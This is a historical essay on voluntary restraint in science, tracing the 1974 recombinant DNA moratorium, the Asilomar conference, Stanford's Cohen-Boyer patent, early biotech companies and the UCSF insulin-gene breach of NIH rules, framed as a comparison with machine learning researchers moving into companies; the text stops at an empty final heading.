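# How the movement of researchers from universities into competing companies affects voluntary restraint

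## Voluntary restraint when nearly all researchers worked in universities

Voluntary restraint means holding back lawful research or development because of the harm it might do. Scientists have seldom tried it as a group. In 1939 a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use, and according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, nobody attempted anything similar until 1974. That summer eleven American biologists called for a moratorium (an agreed suspension of a named kind of work, for a set time or until a condition is met) on some experiments in their field. Researchers in other countries joined them, and the suspension held until a conference replaced it with safety rules seven months later.

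When biologists proposed restraint in 1974, nearly everybody concerned worked in a university or a publicly funded institute. Biologists began founding companies in the second half of the 1970s, and machine learning researchers moved into companies in large numbers after about 2012. People in both fields went on proposing restraint, but they were now addressing researchers whose employers competed with one another. Whether an agreement can hold despite this competition depends on who has to agree, what a defector loses, and whether the parties are individuals or companies. A party here is any person or organisation whose refusal would be enough to defeat the agreement. The 1974 case is a good starting point because almost everything favoured restraint.

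### Recombinant DNA and one postponed experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, usually copied inside bacteria. The method became easy in 1972, when a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, found that the cut ends stick to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. A researcher can therefore cut DNA from two sources, let the ends pair up, and put the joined molecule into a bacterium. The usual carrier is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. People worried largely because strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

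The worry had started before the enzyme, when Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who supervised Mertz, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects the participants' memories of what followed. Berg was annoyed and argued back. Then he consulted several colleagues, found most of them against the experiment, and put it off, though no rule obliged him to. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry because his own career did not depend on the technique.

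### The letter of July 1974

In June 1973 Boyer described the new method at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small summer meeting of biologists. Those still present on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, gives the most detailed account of the next two years in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg met with six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974, and in that one day they decided to ask scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments with the method.

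Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. All eleven signatories held university posts: four at Stanford, two at Harvard, and one each at MIT, San Francisco, Johns Hopkins, Yale and Rockefeller. The list had grown since April. By one journalist's account, which Fredrickson repeats, Cohen had asked to join the committee and Berg had turned him down. When Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had attended the meeting, he threatened to write his own letter and asked Boyer to join him. Cohen and Boyer had done the leading experiments, so a rival letter from them could well have made the moratorium fail. Berg brought Cohen in by calling him, a fellow professor at the same university, and inviting him to sign.

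The signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them:

- building new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The signatories asked only that researchers weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial carriers, a much larger class of experiments. One signatory, David Baltimore of MIT, later explained the difference as strategy. He said the case against the two deferred types was plain enough that people would accept it without much thought, but the arguments about animal DNA were vaguer, and pressing them would have made the whole letter harder to accept. So the moratorium covered the experiments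 that the signatories thought their colleagues would give up. The letter also called for an NIH advisory committee, which became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), and for an international meeting early in 1975.

Scientists appear to have complied with the moratorium. In August 1974 Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum, with hundreds of copies to other biologists, in which he pledged to drop experiments he already had under way. In France a government research agency applied the moratorium when it reviewed grants, so compliance there was not entirely voluntary. Two decades later, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium, even though many scientists disliked both the restrictions and the way the group had announced them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA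 Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same, as does Grace. These three accounts are weaker evidence than they appear, because Grace relies on Berg and Singer, Berg and Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, both helped to organise the effort, and nobody was responsible for checking laboratories. Still, journalists were following the subject closely and would have had reason to report a breach, and none has become part of the history.

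### Asilomar

The international meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg settled the invitation list himself: about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, plus 16 journalists who agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) mentions company representatives among the participants, but only six of the roughly 150 people on Fredrickson's list gave a company address: one each from Merck, General Electric, Searle and the Italian firm Lepetit, and two from the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology. They came as scientists, since no organisation sent a delegation, and one of the Roche researchers, Aaron Shatkin, chaired the working group on animal viruses. Nobody at Asilomar could commit a company to anything, but no such commitment was needed.

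Baltimore opened by telling the audience that if it could not reach consensus, there was no one else to turn to. Consensus looked unlikely. On the second day, the working group on plasmids presented a long scheme of hazard classes and precautions. Joshua Lederberg of Stanford feared that the scheme would become legislation. James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

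A proposal for safer experiments and an evening of talks by lawyers brought the meeting to a decision. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for biological containment, which means using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they cannot survive outside the laboratory. This gave researchers a way to reduce the risk instead of just waiting, and one group stayed up that night designing a safer virus. Among the lawyers, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what damages a scientist might owe if an experiment hurt somebody, and added that the secretary of labor might have authority over the researchers' laboratories. Berg thought afterwards that the lawyers had changed the outcome quite dramatically.

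The organisers wrote a statement overnight. In the morning Brenner proposed a test vote on whether to end the pause and go ahead with safeguards, and nearly everyone voted in favour. At noon Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg.

A graded system replaced the moratorium. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published that June, matched the strictness of containment to the likely danger of an experiment and kept a small class of experiments off limits. The RAC held its first meeting the day after the conference and adopted the provisional text as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Restraint in the United States had by then rested on agreement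 alone for about seven months. The NIH issued its own Guidelines in June 1976.

### What kept people in line

The pause lasted only seven months, but molecular biologists were by all accounts ferociously competitive, and a rival could do a lot in that time. They held back partly because the field was tiny. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a 2025 history of the European side of the affair, describes a summer school in Sicily in 1971 at which Berg spoke about his SV40 work. Some eighty people then sat up until about midnight, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards of genetic engineering. People who might have wanted to do the suspended experiments had often met the people asking them not to. Three months before Pollack rang Berg about Mertz's plan, Berg had written a letter recommending her for Pollack's course. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) quotes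 the letter.

They also depended on peer esteem, the good opinion of fellow scientists, for priority, posts, grants and prizes. Priority, the recognition that one made a discovery first, is in Fredrickson's view the chief personal reward of research, and a scientist can secure it only by publishing the evidence and letting others check it. Anyone who secretly did an experiment suspended under a moratorium therefore gained nothing from it until they published, and publishing would have told every colleague what they had done. This discouraged violations even if journals did not enforce the agreement.

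A reputational sanction is the loss of peer esteem that a researcher suffers for breaking a shared rule. In 1974 such a loss would probably have cost a researcher funding as well, because the NIH supplied more than 90% of research funds in the field, by Baltimore's estimate, and awarded them on the judgement of other scientists. No American grant yet depended on observing the moratorium. But the director of the NIH announced on the day of Berg's press conference that he would act promptly on the letter's recommendations, so a biologist who ignored the moratorium could guess that grants might soon depend on observing it.

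Peer esteem does not automatically favour caution. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to precautions, because he thought the viruses might be dangerous. Watson, who wanted samples for Cold Spring Harbor, confronted him at a meeting. According to the historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, Watson threatened to complain to the director of the NIH, to write to *Science* about what sort of person Lewis was, and to write to Congress. Lewis sent samples the next month. The NIH later asked recipients of such viruses to sign a memorandum promising precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep the promise. They were the same kind of people as the recombinant DNA researchers, working in the same years under the same funders. The difference is most likely visibility, since a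 laboratory can skip a promised precaution without anybody knowing, but researchers gain nothing from making a new recombinant plasmid until others hear of it.

### Self-rule as a motive

Some of the restraint was self-protection. Brenner warned repeatedly that if the scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them and the government would step in. Boyer thought the exercise looked like a self-serving attempt to keep regulators out. Watson, who had helped start it, later complained that he had spent a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science, and came to regard the episode as a mistake.

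Outside the meeting, Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, went further in an open letter to Asilomar. Its members denied that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had also left out biological warfare, the genetic engineering of humans and commercial uses, and Krimsky counted these limits among the meeting's main failings as a way of making policy. *CRISPR Democracy*, an article on gene editing published in Issues in Science and Technology four decades later, concludes from Asilomar that when scientists narrow the questions to the risks they understand best, everyone else has to defer to them. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy lies far more in this approach to scientific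 self-regulation than in any rule the meeting wrote.

Berg and Singer accept that the agenda was deliberately narrow. They say that there was too little time and that the applications people feared were too remote to discuss. Berg and Baltimore have both since credited the narrow agenda with the meeting's success. They contrast it with the later debate over embryonic stem cells, where the disagreements were religious and ethical and similar meetings made no progress. The critics and the organisers largely agree about what happened. The meeting at Asilomar reached agreement because the organisers gave a group of specialists only questions on which specialists could agree, which left many people with no part in the decision.

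Henry Bourne, a historian of the period who relied on Cohen and Boyer, suggests that the atmosphere at the vote was so unpleasant that people were afraid to speak or vote as they believed. Both of his witnesses disliked the proceedings, and the fear had limits, since Cohen objected in front of everyone. But the charge is plausible in a field where researchers' careers depended on their colleagues' opinions of them. The pressure that made the moratorium hold could also have made the consensus look firmer than it was.

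The episode is evidence about whether scientists will hold back, but it provides little evidence about whether holding back prevents disasters. The experiments turned out not to be dangerous, at least in the ways people feared. Berg and Singer could point to millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

### A condition for holding back

The forces at work in 1974 fit into a simple condition. A researcher holds back when

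E + F > G

where E is the expected loss of peer esteem, F is the expected loss of funds, and G is the gain from going first. Each expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a severe penalty counts for little if nobody is likely to find out.

In a field made up of university scientists, the three terms are linked. Colleagues award priority, which is most of G, and they can refuse to honour a discovery that somebody made by breaking the rules. They also sit on the panels that award grants, so a scientist who loses their esteem also loses funding. A defector has to publish to collect the reward, so anyone with something to gain is almost certain to be detected. However, when everyone else has stopped, a defector has no competitors, which makes G larger.

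The condition is crude because it leaves out legal liability and the fear of legislation, both of which weighed on people at Asilomar. It also leaves out conscience, which is separate from concern for esteem. Mertz gave up her experiment in 1971 because she did not want to be responsible for even a minute chance of creating something that killed a million people. These factors would all go on the left-hand side, so E and F alone probably understate how much was holding the biologists back.

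The condition concerns one researcher, but a moratorium needs all of them to comply, which is harder. The following figures are invented and assume that each party decides independently. If a hundred people each comply with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If four companies each comply with probability 0.95, the chance that all four comply is 0.81. But if each company's probability drops to 0.70, that chance falls to 0.24, which is lower than for the hundred individuals. The two groups are equally likely to comply in full when each company's probability is about 0.78. Moving a field's researchers into a few large organisations reduces the number of parties, but this helps only if each organisation remains likely to comply.

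The weak assumption in this calculation is that the scientists chose independently. If a hundred scientists had each complied with probability 0.99, independently of one another, the moratorium would probably have failed, but it held. Either each scientist was much more reliable than that (a nine-in-ten chance of success requires about 0.999), or their choices were correlated. Correlation seems at least as likely, since they watched one another and faced the same sanction. It can also undermine restraint, because parties who follow others in complying may also follow them in defecting.

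### Berg's claim about timing

In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, which Grace quotes, Berg drew on Asilomar to urge scientists in publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the public, as early as possible, on how to regulate a new technology. He warned that once corporate scientists "begin to dominate the research enterprise, it will simply be too late." Berg was writing about agreement on regulation, and he did not say that private restraint among scientists becomes impossible. But in his example, Asilomar, a voluntary pause came first and allowed time to write the rules. This suggests a broader claim worth testing, that self-restraint has to come before corporate scientists dominate a field. The astronomer Martin Rees had made a similar point in 2003, writing that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in the 1970s because the community was much larger and commercial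 pressure had intensified competition.

The condition suggests why they might be right. An investor or an employer can pay for a discovery without asking whether other scientists approve of how it was made. G then grows and no longer depends on colleagues' approval, while a researcher with a company salary has less to fear from a grant panel. The cut-off is less clear, because commercial activity began before the moratorium ended. In November 1974, three months before Asilomar, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA, and Yi shows that Berg already knew of the plan.

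## Biologists become company founders, 1974 to 1982

In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the plasmid method that Cohen and Boyer had worked out the year before. The commercial interest came from a later experiment, in the summer of 1973, when John Morrow, another of Berg's graduate students, worked with Boyer and Cohen to put frog DNA into bacteria. The bacteria copied the DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. Yi treats this as the commercial turning point because it suggested that bacteria could make animal proteins such as insulin. The New York Times reported the work on 20 May 1974, two months before the moratorium letter appeared in *Science*.

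Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's technology licensing office, saw the article and rang Cohen. In an oral history, *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, Reimers (1998) recalled that Cohen agreed the work was important but said he wanted no patents. Reimers argued that no company would pay to develop a drug without a patent to protect it, and that a university could write safety rules into its licences. According to Yi, he also argued that universities should not leave all the profits of basic research to industry. Cohen gave in, and Reimers remembered no objection from Boyer. On 24 June Cohen filed a formal description of the invention with Reimers's office, a month before his name appeared under the letter asking biologists to hold back.

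Reimers filed the application in the middle of the moratorium because American law gave inventors one year from publication to file, and the first Cohen-Boyer paper had come out in November 1973. He first needed the consent of the University of California and the research funders, and he filed a week before the deadline. Many other countries had no such grace period, so the patent could apply only in the United States.

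Berg told Reimers that outsiders might think Stanford was securing its own position while everyone else held back. That suspicion was unfair in one respect. The invention rested on papers published between November 1973 and May 1974, so nobody at Stanford had used the pause to get ahead on the patent. Because Cohen and Boyer did not need to do any of the suspended experiments to get their patent, the episode is weak evidence about whether the moratorium could have withstood commercial temptation.

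### The cost of having held back

Berg was also upset about credit. He pointed out to Reimers that he and Mertz had done earlier work on joining DNA. Reimers replied that nobody can patent an idea alone, and that he would gladly have filed a patent application for Berg's laboratory if it had brought him something that worked.

Berg's laboratory had no such result largely because it had held back. By June 1972 Mertz had joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid that could, in theory, multiply inside *E. coli*. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried it, she said she had destroyed the molecules in a steam steriliser because of the possible hazard. Yi thinks she had a very real chance of being the first to demonstrate gene cloning, the copying of a chosen piece of DNA in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer then succeeded using the joining method that she and Ronald Davis of Stanford had published.

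Yi found that suspending experiments complicated the question of who came first and who counted as an inventor. The evidence mostly concerns private decisions in Berg's laboratory in 1971 and 1972. The general moratorium came later, when the Cohen-Boyer papers were already in print. But the finding is relevant to any later agreement to suspend research. In academic science, a scientist who stops early can still hope for some recognition, because colleagues know how far the work had gone. Under patent law, only the inventors have a claim, and colleagues cannot give a share to someone who stopped on principle. Patents therefore increased what scientists gave up by holding back, even if they had no wish to own one.

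Stanford's attorney asked everyone who had written papers with Cohen and Boyer to sign away any claim to be a co-inventor. Morrow refused, and so did Robert Helling, a University of Michigan biologist who had spent a sabbatical with Boyer. In January 1975 Morrow asked how anyone could patent work funded mainly by the NIH, and insisted that the patent must not restrict other scientists' research. Helling wrote that even the narrowest list of inventors would have to include Morrow, Davis and Mertz. Stanford's attorney kept the list at two, arguing that Cohen and Boyer had conceived the method and Helling had only carried it out.

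Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers told a Stanford administrator that discussions with the university's biochemists had covered three options: handing the invention to an outside body that managed patents, abandoning it, or going ahead. The historian Matthew Cobb believes Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. Stanford went ahead quietly. Some people at Asilomar had heard about the application, and Helling asked Cohen about it there, but Cohen refused to discuss it. Most of the participants therefore voted on safety rules without knowing that two of the field's leading experimenters had a patent pending on its basic method.

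### Safety rules in a licence

News that Stanford was seeking a patent on DNA cloning spread in 1976, and disapproval from colleagues could still sway a scientist. At a symposium at MIT in June, someone in the audience asked whether anybody was patenting the technique. Baltimore, who was chairing, invited Cohen to answer. Cohen said that Stanford intended to make companies follow the NIH Guidelines as a condition of a licence, and some scientists accused him of trying to control their research. Within days he told Reimers that he would not object if the university dropped the patent. He had already given up any personal share of the royalties, and Reimers thought he did so because his colleagues were "all over him".

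Stanford's administrators had been considering how much licensing could improve safety. In a confidential draft, *Licensing Plan*, Reimers (1976) reasoned that a company would hesitate to spend heavily on a product it might not have the right to sell, so refusing licences might discourage some hazardous work. But he accepted that the university could not "legislate morality" through a contract, stop a licensee from doing dangerous research or prevent an accident. He also recorded that Cohen and Boyer worried about their scientific reputations, and that Berg worried people would misunderstand his part in the moratorium.

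Robert Rosenzweig, Stanford's vice president for public affairs, favoured the patent but was franker about the risk in a memorandum to colleagues, *Thoughts on the Patent Question* (Rosenzweig, 1976). He argued that scientists justified the risks of the research by pointing to its benefits, so they ought not to obstruct the companies that could deliver those benefits. He doubted that patents would make biologists secretive, because he had seen no sign of this effect in chemistry or engineering. (He may have been too hopeful. A survey published a decade later, *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology*, found that biotechnology faculty with company funds were much more likely than others to report trade secrets, though it could not establish the cause.) But he expected commercial development to be many times more dangerous than basic research. He wrote that government rules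 would be largely absent and that peer pressure "may well be overwhelmed by the pressure to produce results."

Rosenzweig stated this problem early, and he wanted the commerce to go ahead. He proposed that a Stanford committee of scientists and others, perhaps including outsiders, review each proposed licence for hazards. He also wanted the government's agreement, and in a letter of 18 June he asked Fredrickson for the NIH's view (Rosenzweig 1976).

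The answer took nearly two years. The NIH asked scientists, companies and others to comment on several options, and published the results in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). (DHEW was the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the NIH's parent department.) Universities with a standing patent agreement had first claim to inventions made with the department's money. No commenter wanted to take recombinant DNA out of those agreements or make universities give such patents to the public. Some, including four members of the RAC, wanted the department to own the inventions. The Department of Justice was the only federal agency to dissent. It held that the public interest in this research was so great that the government should own any invention it had paid for.

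In March 1978, Fredrickson recommended that the existing agreements stand, at least for now. Under the analysis, licensees would promise to follow the containment standards in the Guidelines, but the NIH also concluded that patent agreements could not adequately replace a law. Reimers had wanted companies to send the government evidence of compliance. He recalled that the NIH did not want to police them, so Stanford weakened the clause to say roughly that licensees would make efforts to follow the rules.

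Once the Patent Office granted the patent in December 1980, Stanford could in principle have refused any company in the United States permission to use the basic method. No single organisation had held anything like that power in 1974, though the patent did not directly cover foreign production or, on the NIH's reading of the law, research. Stanford chose to spread the method as widely as it could. When Genentech asked for exclusive rights to make all polypeptides (chains of amino acids, which include proteins such as insulin), Reimers refused. He set the royalty on finished products at half a per cent, low enough that companies would sooner pay than sue. More than 200 companies eventually took licences, by the count of NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, and the two universities earned over $100 million. Wide licensing was probably good for medicine, but because Stanford's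 income grew as more companies used the method, the university had little reason to ask them to stop.

### Genentech and its imitators

Boyer had thought about making hormones in bacteria as early as 1974. In March 1975, a month after Asilomar, the Patent Office indicated in a first decision that it would allow most of the claims on the method, and Yi believes this encouraged Boyer to start a company. His partner was Robert Swanson, who had recently lost his job at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Harris (2024), a biotechnology executive, describes the company's founding in *In Pursuit of Unicorns*. Boyer expected their first meeting to last ten minutes, but it ran for several hours in a San Francisco bar. Each put in $500, and they incorporated Genentech on 7 April 1976, eleven weeks before the NIH issued its Guidelines. Swanson persuaded his former employers to pay $100,000 for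 a quarter of the company.

Many of Boyer's colleagues in San Francisco disliked his involvement in Genentech. One, David Martin, told *Science* in 1977 that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab" had tainted personal relations. According to Harris, Boyer sat on Genentech's board but deliberately kept the company's research separate from his own laboratory's. He cannot have done so at the start, because Yi reports that the first investment paid for work on the insulin gene in Boyer's university laboratory. Harris attributes the hostility partly to jealousy, and adds that some of the critics later went into business too.

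Scientists cared about their colleagues' respect, and this affected how they entered commerce. Cohen was campaigning against a law on recombinant DNA and thought he would lose his credibility if he joined a company outright. He instead became a scientific adviser to Cetus, a Californian firm founded in 1971 that had begun with industrial microbes. Disapproval could lead scientists to delay or disguise a move into industry but could not prevent it, since colleagues had no way to make Boyer return the investors' money. Fewer colleagues were in a position to disapprove as more of them took company posts themselves.

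The companies soon crossed borders too. Walter Gilbert of Harvard and Phillip Sharp of MIT set up Biogen in 1978 with scientists from Zürich, Geneva, Edinburgh and Heidelberg. Biogen had its headquarters in Geneva but at first had no laboratory, so the founders and their collaborators did most of the early cloning where they already worked. Harris attributes this to a ban on the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, although by his own dates the city had lifted the ban the year before. Either way, the arrangement shows how easily a company could do its experiments wherever the rules suited it.

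Genentech sold shares to the public on 14 October 1980. They opened at $35 and reached $88 within twenty minutes, before falling back. The company had not yet brought a drug to market, so investors were paying for what its scientists might do next. Biologists with promising techniques could now see that a discovery might be worth a fortune years before it became a product. Cetus raised $108 million the following year, three times as much as Genentech. But Watson told Time, for a cover story on the new firms, that he "wouldn't buy gene-splicing stock for my grandmother."

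The signatories of the 1974 letter give a rough measure of how far the field had moved. By the end of 1980 at least three of the eleven had ties to a company: Boyer to Genentech, Cohen to Cetus, and Berg to DNAX, which he and his Stanford colleague Arthur Kornberg helped launch that year. These three matter more than their number suggests, because Berg had led the moratorium and Cohen and Boyer had done the experiments that prompted it. Berg had also been the best-known opponent of the patent. The drug company Schering-Plough soon bought DNAX, and Reimers estimated that Berg and Kornberg made more from the sale than Cohen had by then received from the patent. Reimers was guessing at the sums and admitted to being "a little cynical" on the subject, so his comparison may be unreliable.

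Cohen also changed his mind about money. According to Reimers, he decided in about 1983 or 1984 to accept his royalties after all, perhaps because of what others were doing. In 1976 a hostile question at a conference had been enough to make him offer to give up the whole patent. Reimers is the only source for this change, and Cohen may have given the money away. Still, the change is what we would expect if the sanction weakened as more of the people who could impose it acquired commercial interests.

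### Universities try to set terms

Owning part of a company involves a university more closely in business than licensing a patent to anyone who wants it, as Stanford had done. In 1980 Harvard considered taking a share in a firm built around the work of Mark Ptashne, one of its molecular biologists. Professors objected that the university would then have a financial interest in the success of some of its staff and might favour them over others. Derek Bok, Harvard's president, dropped the plan that November. Ptashne went on to co-found a company, Genetics Institute, without Harvard as a part-owner, and professors elsewhere remained free to start companies too.

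In March 1982 Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford, brought together the heads of five leading research universities and executives from biotechnology and other companies. They met at Pajaro Dunes, across Monterey Bay from Asilomar. The participants agreed in general terms that contracts with companies should not impose secrecy that harmed teaching or the exchange of results. They left each university to write its own rules on exclusive licences and on professors who held shares in companies.

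The scientists at Asilomar had discussed which of their own experiments to hold back. The university presidents and executives at Pajaro Dunes could commit their organisations, but they had come to discuss the terms on which research would be bought and sold, not hazardous research. Their meeting created no body that could have called for a pause.

### Who would have had to agree in 1982

Cohen's refusal was the greatest threat to the moratorium in 1974, and Berg dealt with it by telephoning him, since they worked at the same university. In 1982 a call might still have persuaded Cohen to sign, but his signature would not have bound Cetus, where he was only an adviser. Boyer had more influence at Genentech, but he would have had to persuade the rest of the board, and the company now had public shareholders. Genentech also had a contract with the drug maker Eli Lilly to produce insulin, and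 stopping that work might have breached it.

Most biologists still worked at universities and needed grants, and a new moratorium would still have needed their consent. It would now also have needed the consent of firms in several countries, whose managers had never been part of the small circle that argued over beer in Sicily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes Watson and the biologist John Tooze describing these years as a drama that began with calls for a moratorium and ended in "a worldwide boom industry based on DNA".

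Some people now belonged to both groups. A professor with a company could undermine an agreement to stop an experiment by continuing it in the university laboratory, or by stopping there and letting the company continue. Colleagues would have found the second much harder to detect, because a company could profit from an experiment without publishing it straight away.

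## The race to clone the insulin gene, 1976 to 1978

Insulin was the first widely used medicine that biologists tried to make with recombinant DNA. Diabetics then injected insulin from cattle and pigs, which often caused allergic reactions. Bacteria carrying the human gene might make human insulin instead. Three groups set out to clone the gene after the NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) compares what each group wanted, drawing on Stephen Hall's history of the race, *Invisible Frontiers*, and on Stern's interviews with some of the scientists.

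William Rutter, who chaired the biochemistry department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), collaborated with a younger colleague, Howard Goodman. Rutter's laboratory studied how the pancreas develops, so the insulin gene suited its research. Under an agreement with the university, the inventors would also receive half the net profits from any patent.

Walter Gilbert of Harvard had helped invent a fast way of reading DNA sequences, for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. He told Stern that insulin was one application of his laboratory's work on getting bacteria to make proteins. Scientific credit was the main reward at first, but in 1978 Biogen, a company he helped found, began paying for the work.

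Genentech, founded in April 1976, had no laboratory of its own, so it paid Boyer's laboratory at UCSF and two scientists at the City of Hope National Medical Center near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura. The NIH had refused to fund Riggs and Itakura's first project because it saw too little practical use for the work. Genentech had the most to lose, because a small company whose only project failed would probably go bankrupt, while a professor who came second could still train students and publish on the gene.

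### The uncertified plasmid

The two university groups started from messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell reads when it makes a protein. An enzyme copies this RNA into DNA, which researchers can join to a plasmid and put into bacteria. Both groups practised on rats. Researchers with NIH money had to follow the Guidelines, which specified the laboratories and plasmids they could use. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only two plasmids for mammalian DNA. The UCSF group wanted to use a third, pBR322, which Boyer's laboratory had designed to be easier to use and less likely to spread between bacteria. Rutter later testified that his researchers had put off experiments while they waited for permission to use a better plasmid.

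*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a US bioethics commission in 1997, describes how two researchers came to use the plasmid pBR322 before it was certified. The RAC provisionally approved the plasmid in mid-January but wanted more safety data, and nobody was allowed to use it until the director of the NIH certified it. Boyer, who was in Miami, phoned his laboratory with news of the approval. A colleague there told Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher with Goodman who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich told Rutter he had heard the plasmid was approved, and Rutter let him go ahead without checking. Peter Seeburg, another postdoctoral researcher, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone. Ullrich apparently did not know that approval and certification were different, and nobody disputes that the breach began as a mistake.

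On 4 February, the researchers in Goodman's laboratory met and learned that pBR322 was still uncertified, so their use of it was no longer a mistake. Ullrich testified years later that he could not remember learning this at the meeting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Transcript of Proceedings at Trial* (1995). But the university's biosafety committee, which investigated soon afterwards, listed him among those who learned it there. It found that the researchers made no new clones after the meeting but kept growing and examining the ones they had. The committee could find "no satisfactory explanation" for this continued work.

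On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that one of the clones contained the rat insulin gene. The events of that month came out fully only in 1995, when the University of California's patent suit against Eli Lilly reached trial and produced letters and notes from the time:

- On 1 March, at a conference in Utah, an NIH official told Goodman plainly that the NIH had not certified pBR322.
- On 9 March Goodman rang Lilly and said that he had the rat clone, but would not say much about how he got it.
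- On 12 March he met representatives of Genentech, who offered him money for salaries and supplies, a consulting post and shares.
- On 15 March he rang Genentech again. His notes of the call include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."
- Between 16 and 19 March Rutter rang DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of the NIH. They agreed that the laboratory would destroy the clones and that Rutter would make no formal report.
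- On 22 and 25 March Rutter and Goodman sent each other identical registered letters. These recorded that they had kept the purified DNA and thought it acceptable to go on sequencing it, since any danger did not lie in the DNA itself.

Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 5 March according to the letters, or on 19 March according to the university's later report. On 18 April the NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, which Cook-Deegan describes as technically inferior and less safe. Ullrich began again with pMB9 on 23 April. Rutter submitted a paper to *Science* 16 days later, on 9 May, and he and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt.

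The trial judge concluded that the DNA sequences in the paper had come from the forbidden plasmid. Much of the evidence he relied on came from Gilbert, Lilly's expert witness, who had been the university's rival in the race. However, Ullrich and the university's own expert both accepted that one of the matches was very unlikely to be due to chance. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed all the DNA, but the judge did not believe them.

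The appeals court reversed his ruling that the university could not enforce its patents. Lourie (1997), writing for the court in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used" but said a patent examiner would not have cared whether the researchers had followed the NIH Guidelines. The university still lost its claims under the rat insulin patent because the application had not adequately described the human DNA it claimed to cover. Breaking the safety rule therefore had no effect on the patent, the main commercial reward for the work.

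### Disclosure and the Senate inquiry

In May 1977 a technician's rumours reached David Martin, the chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee. He raised the matter at a meeting on 3 June, but the committee heard too little to realise that anyone had broken the rules. The NIH office that administered the Guidelines learned of the breach only on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, rang to ask about it. Wade's article appeared on 30 September, nearly eight months after the meeting in Goodman's laboratory.

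The story spread quickly. Science News' *Insulin Gene Researchers Admit Breach of Rules* (1977) is dated the next day. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were asking how UCSF had worked so fast under such strict rules when Harvard was taking considerably longer. Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, told the newspaper that only self-regulation by scientists could prevent a similar breach at the university.

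In November a Senate subcommittee under Adlai Stevenson III questioned Rutter and Boyer. The senators were considering whether to extend federal rules to all recombinant DNA research, including work that the NIH did not fund. Rutter told them that the use of pBR322 had no commercial motive and no connection to Genentech. After reading Goodman's notes, the judge found in 1995 that Rutter had not been candid. Neither the senators nor the NIH had those notes at the time of the hearing.

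### What the breach cost

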